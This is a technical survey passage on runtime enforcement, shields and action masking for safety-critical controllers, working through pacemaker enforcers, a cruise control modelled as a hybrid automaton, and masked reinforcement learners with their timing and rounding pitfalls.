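At tick 4, the enforcer still has a choice of corrections. It could send no pace or send an atrial pace, since AP does not appear in P4. The basic algorithm picks at random among the permitted outputs, so it might stimulate the atria for no medical reason. A variant in the paper's appendix changes as few signals as possible, so it would only switch VP off, because replacing VP with AP changes two.

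### When a permitted output always exists

An enforcer that must release an output at every tick needs at least one permitted output each time. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that it always has one exactly when every reachable state of the automaton, except the violation state, has a path of at least one step to an accepting state. A state here includes the clock values, and an accepting state is one in which the trace so far obeys the rule. Their counterexample is an automaton that accepts anything at the first tick and nothing at the second. The enforcer must still release something at the second tick, and any output it releases breaks the rule.

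A shield requires that the system be able to stay safe whatever the environment does. The enforcer needs only one safe path, because it can replace inputs as well as outputs. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers the edited signals and not the heart itself.

P2 and P4 can conflict. Suppose URI is 500 milliseconds, AVI is 150, and the atria contract 300 milliseconds after the last ventricular event. P4 forbids a pace before 500 milliseconds, but P2 requires a ventricular event by 450. If the heart does not beat naturally by then, the algorithm can satisfy both rules only by switching VS on in the edited trace, which reports to the pacemaker a ventricular contraction that never happened.

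Real pacemakers resolve this conflict by postponing the ventricular pace until URI has passed. An engineer could write the same exception into P2. Pinisetty and colleagues leave priorities between rules to future work.

### Meeting the deadline

As the login example showed, an enforcer cannot enforce a deadline by blocking alone. This enforcer can also switch VP on, which makes the pace causable, so it can enforce P5.

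In the trace above, the last ventricular event that reached the heart was the pace at tick 5. Suppose LRI is 6 ticks and the pacemaker sends nothing more. At tick 11, $v$ reaches 6, and the enforcer first reads VS. If the heart has just beaten naturally, no pace is needed. Otherwise, every output without VP leads to a violation, so the enforcer sends VP itself. It intervenes at the last permitted tick, as WhyEnf does when it deletes data on the last day.

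P5 in LTL is $\mathsf{G}\big((\textit{VS}\lor\textit{VP})\to\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}^{\le 5}(\textit{VS}\lor\textit{VP})\big)$, where $\mathsf{F}^{\le 5}$ means "now or within the next five steps". The enforcer can guarantee that it sends the pulse, but not that the heart muscle responds.

### Rounding time limits to ticks

A doctor sets limits in milliseconds, and the automaton needs them in whole ticks. If $C$ is the limit and $T$ the length of a tick, the number of ticks is either $\lfloor C/T\rfloor$ (rounded down) or $\lceil C/T\rceil$ (rounded up). Pinisetty and colleagues allow both, but only one is safe for each kind of rule. With a tick of 7 milliseconds, for example:

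| Rule | Exact limit | Rounded down | Rounded up | Safe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4, minimum gap | 500 ms | 71 ticks = 497 ms | 72 ticks = 504 ms | up |
| P5, deadline | 1,000 ms | 142 ticks = 994 ms | 143 ticks = 1,001 ms | down |

The safe choice is to round the minimum gap up and the deadline down, because the opposite roundings would allow a pace too early or too late, respectively. This shortens the period in which pacing is allowed, here from 500–1,000 milliseconds to 504–994.

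Either way, the rounding error is always less than one tick, and it does not accumulate because the clocks restart. The prototype uses ticks of 1 millisecond, while the pacemaker's specification allows errors of 5 milliseconds in either direction, so the choice has no practical effect there. It would matter for a slower controller or a stricter specification.

Sensing adds a second error. The enforcer registers a natural beat only at the next tick, up to one tick late, so the actual gap between that beat and a following pace is slightly longer than the counted gap. This is harmless for P4 but can violate P5. To meet a strict deadline after a natural beat, the enforcer must therefore count one tick fewer, as in the login example.

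The calculation also assumes that all ticks have the same length. If the device started a new tick as soon as it finished the last one, some ticks would be shorter, and a minimum gap counted in ticks could end too soon. Enforcers that can act between ticks avoid counting them. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*.

### The cost of enforcement

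Pinisetty and colleagues ran a simulated heart, a simple pacemaker program and the enforcer together on an 800 MHz ARM processor. Each run lasted 100,000 ticks, or 100 seconds of simulated time, and they averaged the results of ten runs. They used two heart models, a detailed one with 33 nodes and a much simpler one that produces beats at random.

| Enforced rules | Added time, detailed heart | Added time, simple heart |
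|---|---|---|
| one rule (P1 to P5 separately) | 0.67–1.42% | 6.59–10.14% |
| P2 and P3 together | 4.61% | 25.02% |

The percentages depend mostly on how long the simulated heart takes to compute. A pacemaker in a real patient would not run that simulation, so the absolute times are more informative. Of the 1,000 microseconds available per tick, enforcing a single rule added less than 1, and enforcing P2 and P3 together added at most 2.4. With the detailed heart, enforcing both rules together added about twice the sum of the times they added separately.

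The longest tick took 583 microseconds without an enforcer, and adding one changed this by less than about 0.5%. The heart and pacemaker were black boxes, so this maximum comes from repeated simulation, and a longer tick is possible. The experiments measured only speed and did not test how the enforcer's corrections would affect a patient.

### A wearable monitor that can only warn

An enforcer between heart and pacemaker requires a new implant. *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2018) proposed a monitor for patients who already have a pacemaker. The proposal followed a US recall of about 465,000 pacemakers that were vulnerable to hacking. The monitor would run on a wearable device such as a smartwatch and use an electrocardiogram (ECG) to measure the heart's electrical activity through the skin. The P wave of the ECG marks an atrial event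 and the R wave a ventricular one. The doctor enters the same time limits in the pacemaker and the wearable, and the wearable sounds an alarm if the heartbeat violates them.

The wearable has no connection to the pacemaker, so it gives attackers no new way to reach the pacemaker, which needs no changes. But the wearable can only report violations after they happen. In the paper's example for P4, the minimum gap is 900 milliseconds and R waves arrive at 208 and 451 milliseconds. The monitor reports a violation at 451 milliseconds, when the second R wave arrives. The rule covers all R waves, so a natural early beat would also set off the alarm.

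Missing beats are a bigger problem because the published algorithm runs only when it detects a new wave. If a beat is late, the alarm doesn't sound until the next wave arrives. If the heart stops completely, no wave arrives and the algorithm reports nothing. A timer that expires at the deadline would fix this.

Pinisetty and colleagues tested their software on a half-hour recording of one 63-year-old man with a pacemaker, but did not build the device. They added artificial atrial pacing pulses to the recording. Processing two heartbeats took about 212 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and finding the waves took nearly all of that time. The man was at rest, and the software would not detect waves reliably during exercise.

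### An enforcer in hardware

*Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) points out that a warning may come too late to stop an attack. The paper returns to enforcement but builds the enforcer as a separate circuit, customised for each patient. Software is easier to attack because it can be altered after installation, and an attacker who controls an enforcer controls every signal to the heart.

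Roop describes how the circuit counters three attacks. If an attacker switches pacing off, the deadlines in P2, P3 and P5 make the enforcer pace. If the attacker speeds pacing up, P4 blocks the extra paces. P1 prevents simultaneous pacing of both chambers.

Before the circuit is used, a model checker verifies that no combination of inputs can lead from a state that obeys the rules to a violation. The check took 0.06 seconds for a circuit that enforces P1 to P4 together and 12.6 seconds for all five rules. The four-rule circuit adds a delay of at least 204 nanoseconds and uses an estimated 0.08 milliwatts.

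| Problem | Wearable monitor | Software enforcer | Hardware enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pace too soon | alarm afterwards | blocks the pace | blocks the pace |
| missing pace | alarm at the next wave | paces at the deadline | paces at the deadline |
| attacker alters the implant's software | alarm if the timing breaks a rule | may be altered too | keeps enforcing |
| the monitor or enforcer itself fails | pacemaker works as before | pacing may fail | pacing may fail |

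The last row is the main argument for the wearable. A hardware enforcer can keep the heart beating after the pacemaker fails, but Roop notes that the whole system then depends on the enforcer. Fixed hardware also cannot be reprogrammed if the patient later needs different limits.

Editing in both directions may also be harder to extend to several connected controllers. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* makes this criticism of a later industrial version of the method.

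### From programmed to learned controllers

The pacemakers in all these papers are programmed, not learned. But the enforcer treats the pacemaker as a black box, so the enforcer's guarantees, like those of a shield, would also hold for a neural network if it always produced its output in time.

Answering in time is difficult for neural networks. *TensorFlow Lite*, a common tool for running them on small devices, requires Linux, which makes it impractical to prove an upper limit on the running time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) discusses alternatives, including a proposal by Roop and others to write networks in a language built around ticks and run them on a processor with predictable timing. This work concerns timing and does not add an enforcer.

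Other researchers have built different enforcers for neural controllers. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) presents Aegis, which generates small programs that correct a network's unsafe commands. In tests on eight control systems, these programs corrected every unsafe command and intervened about a third less often than an earlier method's shields.

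Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements*, trained a reinforcement learner to pace a simulated heart whose ventricles miss every third beat. A standard pacemaker replaces the missing beat at a fixed time, and patients can feel the irregularity. The learner earned more reward the more closely it matched the heart's own rhythm. A shield blocked unsafe paces. It was computed from rules written in duration calculus, a logic that can also measure the total time a condition has held.

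The learner often tried to pace immediately after an atrial beat, when pacing is forbidden, and the shield stopped it each time. It eventually learned to pace two time units after a missing beat was due. The reward encouraged this delay so that the pacemaker would not override natural beats. When the heart was beating fast and the missing beat was due at 6 units, the same delay would have meant pacing at 8. That would have broken the minimum gap between ventricular events, so the learner learned to pace at 9.

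## A cruise control whose commands are delayed, dropped or added

The login enforcer denies an early login, and the pacemaker enforcer discards an early pace. An enforcer can also hold an early action until the minimum gap has passed. *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2012) introduced enforcers that change only the timing of actions. Changing only the timing works well for messages but less well for a car, whose enforcer must also drop and add commands.

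### Holding an action until the gap is over

Suppose $b$ may occur no sooner than 5 time units after $a$, and $a$ occurs at time 0. If $b$ arrives at time 2, the enforcer holds it until time 5. If $b$ arrives at time 7, the enforcer releases it immediately.

The enforcer computes release times from a timed automaton, a finite automaton whose clocks measure continuous time instead of counting ticks. The gap therefore ends at exactly 5, without the rounding that the login example needed. One clock $x$ is enough for this rule. Each $a$ resets it to 0, and the automaton accepts $b$ only if $x\ge 5$. When an action arrives $\delta$ time units after the previous one, the enforcer looks for the shortest interval, no shorter than $\delta$, after which the automaton accepts the action:

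$$\delta'=\min\{\,d\ge\delta \mid \text{the automaton accepts the action after } d \text{ time units}\,\}.$$

For the $b$ at time 2, $\delta=2$ and $\delta'=5$. For the $b$ at time 7, both are 7. The enforcer puts the action in a queue, and a second process releases it when $\delta'$ time units have passed since the previous release.

Soundness still means that the output obeys the rule. Transparency now means that the enforcer releases the same actions in the same order and never shortens the interval between two consecutive actions. A third condition, optimality, requires it to release each action as early as the other two conditions permit.

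Because the enforcer cannot shorten the intervals between actions, one delay also delays every later action. If $b$ arrives at times 2 and 7, the enforcer releases it at times 5 and 10, although releasing the second $b$ at 7 would not have broken the rule. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, by Renard, Falcone and colleagues, uses a weaker condition, under which the enforcer may not release an action before it arrives but may shorten intervals to make up for an earlier delay. Their enforcer would release the second $b$ at time 7.

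Pinisetty and colleagues suggest using delay in a firewall that protects a server from floods of requests. If the firewall enforces a minimum gap of 5 time units, requests that arrive at times 4 and 5 reach the server at times 4 and 9. But in a real flood, the queue keeps growing. If one request arrives every time unit, about 800 are waiting after 1,000 units. A practical firewall would also have to drop requests, and Pinisetty and colleagues leave the effects of limited memory to future work.

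### Rules that delay cannot rescue

Holding an action can lengthen the gap between two actions, but it cannot fix a missed deadline. If $b$ must follow $a$ within 3 time units but arrives 5 units after it, holding $b$ only makes it later. The enforcer could also hold $a$, but under the transparency requirement it may not shorten the gap.

Some rules with an upper limit are still partly enforceable. *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a resource that must be released between 15 and 20 time units after being granted. Suppose the grant arrives at time 3 and the release at time 13, 5 units too soon. The enforcer cannot forward the grant at time 3, because a suitable release might never follow. It forwards the grant at time 13, when the release arrives, and forwards the release at time 28. If the release had come 25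 units after the grant, no delay could have corrected the trace.

This method assumes that holding an action does not affect what the sender does next. If a user can start work only after the grant goes through, an enforcer that holds the grant until the release arrives will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues' email example has the same problem.

The enforcer can even block a trace that obeys the rule. Another rule in the 2014 paper requires a request within the first 5 time units and a grant within the first 10. A request at time 3 and a grant at time 7 satisfy it. But the enforcer must hold the request until the grant arrives, because the grant might never come. By time 7 the request's deadline has passed, so the enforcer outputs nothing. Pinisetty and colleagues point out that letting the enforcer shorten intervals would not help, because the request would still miss its deadline. Minimum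 gaps avoid this problem because they set only lower limits, so the enforcer can compute the release time as soon as the action arrives.

The theory assumes that the enforcer computes instantly. The 2012 prototype handled only 37 events per second in traces of 100 events and about 4 per second in traces of 1,000, because it recomputed the whole trace after each event. The 2014 version needed less than a millisecond per event for safety properties, even in traces of 90,000 events. Ignoring that time introduces an error of less than 1% for rules whose time limits are at least a tenth of a second.

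### Commands that go stale

A delayed command can obey the rule and still be wrong by the time it takes effect. In an example from Renard and colleagues, several users share a storage device. A program may write only when nobody else has locked the device and at least 2 time units have passed since the last lock ended. The enforcer can delay writes but not locks.

| Time | Event | What the enforcer does |
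|---|---|---|
| 2 | another user locks the device | notes the lock |
| 4 | the program asks to write | holds the write |
| 5 | the lock ends | schedules the write for time 7 |
| 6 | someone locks the device again | cancels the scheduled release |
| 8 | the lock ends | schedules the write for time 10 |
| 10 | no new event | releases the write |

The write goes out 6 time units after the program requested it. If the program chose the data at time 4, the write may erase a change that another user made between times 6 and 8.

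Enforcement by delay is better suited to streams of messages than to controllers that must react at once. A server can usually process a request a few seconds late, but a car's controller chooses each command for the current speed and distance, and the same command may cause a crash three seconds later. Pinisetty and colleagues therefore ruled out delay for enforcers that run in ticks, such as the pacemaker's. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) likewise requires shields for hardware to act without delay.

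### A car that must stay more than 10 metres behind

Sarwar and colleagues combine delayed, dropped and added commands in an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The rule is $\mathsf{G}(d>10)$, where $d$ is the distance to the car ahead in metres.

The car starts at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind a car that keeps a constant 50 kilometres per hour (13.89 metres per second). Once a second, the controller sends a command, such as "accelerate", "cruise", "decelerate" or "brake", or a "stutter", which continues the previous action. The controller is faulty and sends "accelerate" at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, "cruise" at 6 and "accelerate" again at 9, with stutters in between. Without an enforcer, the car is travelling at about 22 metres per second when it starts to cruise, speeds up again after 9 seconds and comes within 10 metres of the car ahead before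 the 15-second simulation ends.

The enforcer changes the commands as follows.

| Time (s) | From the controller | To the car | Distance (m) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | accelerate | stutter | 98.9 | too close to accelerate, so the enforcer holds the command |
| 1.29 | – | accelerate | 100.0 | the distance has reached 100 metres |
| 2.0 and 3.0 | accelerate | accelerate | over 100 | permitted |
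| 5.22 | – | cruise (added) | 100.0 | the distance is falling below 100 metres |
| 6.0 | cruise | cruise | 95.6 | permitted, but the car is already cruising |
| 9.0 | accelerate | stutter | 79.2 | too close to accelerate |
| 10.67 | – | decelerate (added) | 70.0 | too close to keep cruising |

At 15 seconds, the car is 55.6 metres behind and only about 1 metre per second faster than the car ahead.

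### Hybrid automata

The formula $\mathsf{G}(d>10)$ contains no information about how the distance changes, so a monitor built from it alone would detect a violation only when it happened. Sarwar and colleagues therefore write the rule as a hybrid automaton. Like a timed automaton, it has a finite number of locations and variables that change continuously. In a timed automaton, every variable is a clock that advances at the same speed as real time. In a hybrid automaton, variables can follow any differential equations, and each location can have its own. For the car, these are

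$$\dot d = 13.89 - v,\qquad \dot v = a,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is its acceleration, and the dot stands for the rate of change.

The automaton has one location for each of the five driving modes and a sixth for a violation. Each mode has an invariant, a condition that must hold while the car is in that mode. The invariant for accelerating is a distance of more than 100 metres. Cruising is possible down to about 70 metres. Each transition to another mode has a guard, a condition that must hold when the car switches.

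### Choosing a correction between ticks

At each tick, the enforcer computes how the variables will change and whether the present mode's invariant will fail before the next tick. This is a simple case of reachability analysis, which determines the states that a system can get into. At 5 seconds, the car is 101.11 metres behind, travels at 18.72 metres per second and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. After another $s$ seconds, the distance is

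$$d(s)=101.11+(13.89-18.72)\,s-\tfrac12\cdot 3\,s^2.$$

It falls to 100 metres at $s\approx 0.22$, so the enforcer adds "cruise" at 5.22 seconds. An enforcer that could act only at ticks would have to add the command at 5 seconds, earlier than necessary, or at 6 seconds, when the car would be travelling at 21.7 metres per second instead of 19.4.

The enforcer chooses its output by these rules:

- If the controller's command is permitted, the enforcer forwards it.
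- If the command is not permitted but the present mode can continue, the enforcer holds the command and sends a stutter.
- If the invariant fails and the held command is now permitted, the enforcer releases it.
- If the invariant fails and the enforcer holds no command, or holds one that is still not permitted, it adds a permitted action. It discards any command it was holding.

The enforcer initially holds both "accelerate" commands, at 1.0 and 9.0 seconds. It releases the first at 1.29 seconds because the distance has grown to 100 metres. When cruising has to end at 10.67 seconds, the car is even closer than before, so the enforcer discards the second command and adds "decelerate".

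Holding commands can make them stale again. In the published algorithm, a held command never expires, and forwarding a newer command does not cancel it. A held "accelerate" could therefore be forwarded long after the controller had changed to "cruise". Cancelling the held command whenever the controller sends a new one would fix this.

### When a safe correction exists

Sarwar and colleagues call a rule enforceable if every state that satisfies its mode's invariant has an action leading to another such state outside the violation location. The stutter must not count, because it is always available and would make every rule enforceable.

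The condition covers only the next action, which is not enough by itself. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 11 metres behind the car ahead, can still switch to braking but will come within 10 metres anyway. A shield like the water valve's finds such states by searching backwards from the violation. Here, the engineers have to choose invariants that exclude these states.

To set the limits of the modes, Sarwar and colleagues use a curve that gives the highest safe speed at each distance:

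$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{v_f^2+2K(d-10)},$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the car ahead and $K$ is the strongest possible braking. At this speed, if both cars braked to a standstill at rate $K$ from the same moment, the rear car would stop exactly 10 metres behind the other.

The resulting enforcer intervenes much earlier than the 10-metre rule alone requires. At 10.67 seconds, the rear car is 5.5 metres per second faster than the car ahead. If the car ahead kept its speed, the rear car could approach to 15 metres, brake at 3 metres per second squared, and still stay 10 metres away. The enforcer slows it down at 70 metres. It is therefore transparent with respect to the automaton, but not to $\mathsf{G}(d>10)$.

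### The car ahead, the sensors and the computer

The early intervention helps if the car ahead slows down. Suppose that car brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared, which takes 16 metres. A car following at 19.4 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 63 metres to stop, so it must be at least 57 metres behind when both begin to brake. The 70-metre limit leaves enough room.

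Faster cars may not have enough room, because the curve uses a $K$ of 6 metres per second squared while the example limits the car's braking to 3. At 100 metres, the curve permits 128 kilometres per hour with the stronger braking but only 97 with the weaker. A car travelling at 128 at that distance with the weaker brakes could hit the car ahead if that car stopped suddenly.

The enforcer also needs up-to-date measurements. It is defined to observe the environment at every tick, but the published algorithm reads the distance and speeds only once, at the start, and then computes them from its equations. If the car ahead braked at 7 seconds, this algorithm would keep using the wrong distance. Reading the sensors at every tick would limit the error, but if the car ahead braked at 6 metres per second squared just after one tick, the distance at the next tick could still be 3 metres shorter than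 predicted.

Sensor errors weaken the guarantee. If a sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the enforcer may let the car come to just over 5 metres from the one ahead. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can add it to the limit, which in this case means requiring a measured distance of more than 15 metres instead of 10. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work.

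Finally, the enforcer must finish its calculation in time. No algorithm can decide which states are reachable for hybrid automata in general, so Sarwar and colleagues restrict their method to classes where this is possible, such as timed automata and automata whose variables change at rates within fixed bounds. The car's equations do not fit these classes, because how fast the distance changes depends on the speed. But the enforcer only has to follow one known state for up to a second, which requires solving at most a quadratic equation.

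On a laptop, the enforcer responded to each event in 4.67 milliseconds on average. Processing the whole trace took 15.098 seconds, including the 15 seconds the trace itself lasts. When the car is approaching the one ahead at 5.5 metres per second, the gap shrinks by less than 3 centimetres in 4.67 milliseconds. However, a safety guarantee depends on the slowest response, and Sarwar and colleagues report only the average. Their simulation also applies each new acceleration immediately, whereas real brakes and engines take time to respond.

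## Reinforcement learners whose actions have preconditions about the past

The cruise control's engineers chose its distance limits by hand. Constructing a shield computes such limits automatically, but it can take time and memory doubly exponential in the length of the safety formula. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) avoids this doubly exponential computation by using a separate formula for each action. The formula describes the history that must precede the action, and the learner can choose the action only while the formula is true. For "never $b$ after $a$", the precondition of $b$ is $\neg\mathsf{P}\,a$, and the other actions need none.

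### Where the two exponentials come from

Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, attribute the exponential complexity of building a shield entirely to translating the formula into a deterministic automaton.

*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) describes two steps for converting a formula of LTL on finite traces into a deterministic automaton. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, and the second makes it deterministic. Each step can increase the size exponentially.

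Suppose a machine reads any number of $n$-bit codes, then a stop signal and one last code, which must differ from all the earlier ones. An LTL formula of length about $n^2$ can express this rule by requiring each earlier code to differ from the last one in at least one bit.

1. A nondeterministic automaton can guess the last code at the start and compare every earlier code with the guess. It needs separate states for each of the $2^n$ possible guesses.
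2. A deterministic automaton cannot guess, so it has to remember which codes have appeared. There are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of codes.

With five-bit codes, that makes 32 guesses but more than 4 billion sets.

The history determines whether each part of a past formula is true, so a monitor for the formula can be deterministic. A formula with $n$ parts has at most $2^n$ combinations of truth values, which is singly exponential in $n$.

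This does not make the code rule easier. A monitor still needs one bit for each possible code, so a past formula for the rule must have length at least on the order of $2^n$. Past formulas save work only when the rule can be stated briefly in terms of the past. De Giacomo and colleagues recommend them for such rules and warn that the best known translations between future and past formulas can be triply exponential.

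### One stored bit for each temporal operator

Havelund and Roşu's monitors store two bits for each part of a past formula. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that one bit for each temporal operator is enough. All bits start at 0. In the following rules, $m$ is the stored bit.

| Formula | Value at step $t$ | Bit to store for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| previously, $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ | $m$ | $\varphi_t$ |
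| once, $\mathsf{P}\varphi$ | $\varphi_t\lor m$ | $(\mathsf{P}\varphi)_t$ |
| since, $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ | $\psi_t\lor(\varphi_t\land m)$ | $(\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi)_t$ |

In a nested formula, the monitor evaluates the inner parts first.

The monitor checks a precondition before the learner acts, so the formula refers to the history up to the last completed step. For a minimum gap that forbids $b$ in the three steps after each $a$, the precondition of $b$ is

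$$\neg(a\lor\mathsf{Y}a\lor\mathsf{YY}a),$$

which means that none of the last three actions was $a$. The table follows this rule and "never $b$ after $a$" through the same trace. Each row gives the values just before the learner chooses.

| Step | $\mathsf{P}a$ | $a$ | $\mathsf{Y}a$ | $\mathsf{YY}a$ | $b$ under "never $b$ after $a$" | $b$ under the gap | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
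| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | permitted | permitted | $b$ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | permitted | permitted | $a$ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | blocked | blocked | $c$ |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | blocked | blocked | $c$ |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | blocked | blocked | $c$ |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | blocked | permitted | $c$ |

The bit for $\mathsf{P}a$ stays at 1 forever. For the gap, the 1 moves one column to the right at each step and disappears after the third.

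Long gaps take a lot of memory in this form. A gap of 3,000 steps needs about 3,000 bits, while the clock variable in the login example needed 12. If $a$ can occur at any step, the bits can form $2^{3000}$ combinations. Nesting the operators, as in $a\lor\mathsf{Y}(a\lor\mathsf{Y}(a\lor\dots))$, reduces the number of combinations to about 3,000, because the bits then record only how long ago the most recent $a$ occurred.

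### Adding the bits to the learner's state

The mask removes actions from the learner's choices, and the learner also receives the truth values behind it. Varricchione and colleagues define a larger Markov decision process whose states are pairs $(s,v)$, where $s$ is the original state and $v$ is the set of the mask's formulas and subformulas that are currently true. The available actions are

$$A'(s,v)=A(s)\cap\{a\mid\varphi_a\in v\},$$

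where $A(s)$ contains the actions that are possible in $s$ and $\varphi_a$ is the precondition of $a$. Rewards stay the same. An optimal policy for this larger process earns as much as any policy that obeys the preconditions, even one that uses the whole history. The number of inputs to the learner grows in proportion to the length of the mask's formulas, and the number of states grows at most exponentially.

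The learner needs the truth values because a list of permitted actions contains too little information. At steps 3 and 5 in the table, the gap rule blocks $b$ and permits everything else. But $b$ becomes available again three steps after step 3 and only one step after step 5. If $b$ earns a large reward, waiting for it may be worthwhile only at step 5. As with a hidden shield state, a learner that cannot tell these two situations apart no longer faces a Markov decision process.

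The learning algorithm must respect the mask in two places. When the learner explores at random, it draws only from the permitted actions, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. When Q-learning estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, it must also assume that the next action is a permitted one:

$$Q\big((s,v),a\big)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A'(s',v')}Q\big((s',v'),a'\big).$$

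Here the arrow means the estimate moves towards the value on the right. Without the restriction, the learner would credit an action with rewards it could collect only by breaking the rule.

Some learners, such as a language model that writes its choice as text, can always produce a forbidden action. *VAM* (2026), which trains a model on chess, also adds the mask to the state. If the model chooses a move outside the mask, the environment imposes a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. This is equivalent to a strict mask only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

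### A party robot and a racing boat

Varricchione and colleagues tested two tasks on 5×5 grids. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests. It must not serve anyone a second drink or a second snack, or give alcohol to children. The robot itself cannot recognise children or remember whom it has served, but the mask has its own facts about the guests. The robot may serve food to guest $g$ only if

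$$\textit{at}_g\land\textit{holding\_food}\land\neg\mathsf{P}\,\textit{served\_food}_g.$$

The restraining bolt, an earlier method, adds rewards for following temporal-logic rules but does not block actions that break them, as the mask does. In a comparison over ten runs of 4,000 episodes each, the learner with the mask earned a higher median reward than the learner with the bolt and learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. The learner with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, while the mask made violations impossible.

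The second task is a boat race from a set of tests for flawed rewards. The boat should complete clockwise laps. It loses 1 point per step and gains 3 whenever it reaches a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so it can profit by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. The mask permits a move to the west only if

$$\neg(\textit{north}\lor\textit{west})\;\mathsf{S}\;(\textit{south}\lor\textit{east}),$$

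which means that the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one. The other directions have similar formulas. After 200,000 training steps, the masked learner completed laps optimally, for a score of 100. An ordinary Q-learner scored 0, because it made as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones. The comparison is rather one-sided, since the mask leaves the boat hardly any useful move except the next clockwise one. The designer had solved most of the task before training began.

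### Any shield can become a mask, at a price

Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a mask that permits exactly the same actions. The proof uses the fact that an automaton built from an LTL formula cannot count in cycles, so it cannot check, for example, whether $a$ has occurred an even number of times. For each state of such an automaton, there is therefore a past formula that is true of exactly the traces that lead to that state. The mask uses these formulas to give each action a precondition that is true exactly when the shield permits the action.

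This result concerns what masks can express and does not reduce the computation needed to obtain them. The proof starts from a finished shield, which already requires the doubly exponential construction, and the mask also needs access to the current state of the shield's environment model. In a talk on the method, Alechina (2023) says that translation works in both directions but that the resulting formulas can be very large. Designers save computation by writing short preconditions directly.

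### Dead ends that the designer must foresee

A precondition contains no information about what may happen after the action. For the hot-water tank, a shield's construction finds by backward search that opening the valve is safe up to 93 litres and closing it is safe from 4. In *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, an earlier workshop paper on the method, Varricchione and colleagues worked out the same two numbers themselves and wrote them into the mask:

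$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi_{\textit{open}}&=\textit{level}\le 93\land(\textit{closed}\to\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{closed}\land\mathsf{YY}\,\textit{closed})\\
\varphi_{\textit{close}}&=\textit{level}\ge 4\land(\textit{open}\to\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{open}\land\mathsf{YY}\,\textit{open})
\end{aligned}$$

If the designer had written "below 100" instead of "at most 93", the learner could have opened the valve at 98 litres and would then have had to keep it open while the tank overflowed.

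Even with the right numbers, these formulas can leave the learner with no permitted action. Suppose it opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 95 a second later. To keep the valve open, the learner must choose "open" again, but this is forbidden because the level is now above 93. It cannot choose "close" either, because the valve has not been open for three seconds. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always permitted, but their own example violates this assumption.

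The limit of 93 litres should apply only when the valve is closed. A valve that has been open for three seconds or more needs a different limit:

$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi_{\textit{open}}=\;&(\textit{closed}\to\textit{level}\le 93\land\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{closed}\land\mathsf{YY}\,\textit{closed})\\
\land\;&(\textit{open}\land\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{open}\land\mathsf{YY}\,\textit{open}\to\textit{level}\le 97).
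\end{aligned}$$

The formula for "close" needs the same repair, with limits of 4 litres for an open valve and 2 litres for one that has been closed for at least three seconds. The mask then permits the same actions as the shield, but the designer has to find four limits, and the method doesn't reveal if one is missing.

Varricchione and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must specify the conditions for each action directly. They recommend masks when safety rules correspond closely to single actions, or when no abstraction of the environment is available, as may happen with machines that learn in the real world. They recommend shields when a rule restricts how the system may develop in the future. This division works well for "never $b$ after $a$" and for minimum gaps between actions. Only $b$ can violate such a rule, so blocking it at the last moment is early enough, provided the learner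 can do something else. In contrast, the tank's level can violate a rule whatever the learner does at that moment.

A designer can add some foresight by including a forecast in a precondition. In one problem in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, the law limits how often the learner may use the "off" action. The mask permits this action only when predicted consumption exceeds a threshold, which reserves its limited uses for the periods that matter most. Without the mask, the learner found no effective policy in a million steps, however accurate the forecast was.

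### Applying preconditions during training or afterwards

An engineer can also add preconditions to a policy that is already trained. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compared this with two alternatives, using the same preconditions for all three. The preconditions concern the present state. For example, a robot's gripper must be open and at the block before it grasps. In a maze task, the agent had to find a hidden key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

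| Use of the preconditions | Success in the maze |
|---|---|
| none | 88.8% |
| only after training | 90.0% |
| during and after training | 98.2% |
| a network learns to imitate them | 93.8% |

Adding preconditions after training helped little, because the policy had never learned to reach some of the states where the right action becomes possible. With a simulated robot arm, all versions succeeded about 97% of the time, but the two that used the preconditions during training reached that rate in about 100,000 steps instead of 250,000. Part of the gain arises because the software, unlike an ordinary mask, also carries out an action automatically once its precondition holds, so the learner only has to navigate. Automatic execution suits grasping, but it would be a poor rule for sending messages.

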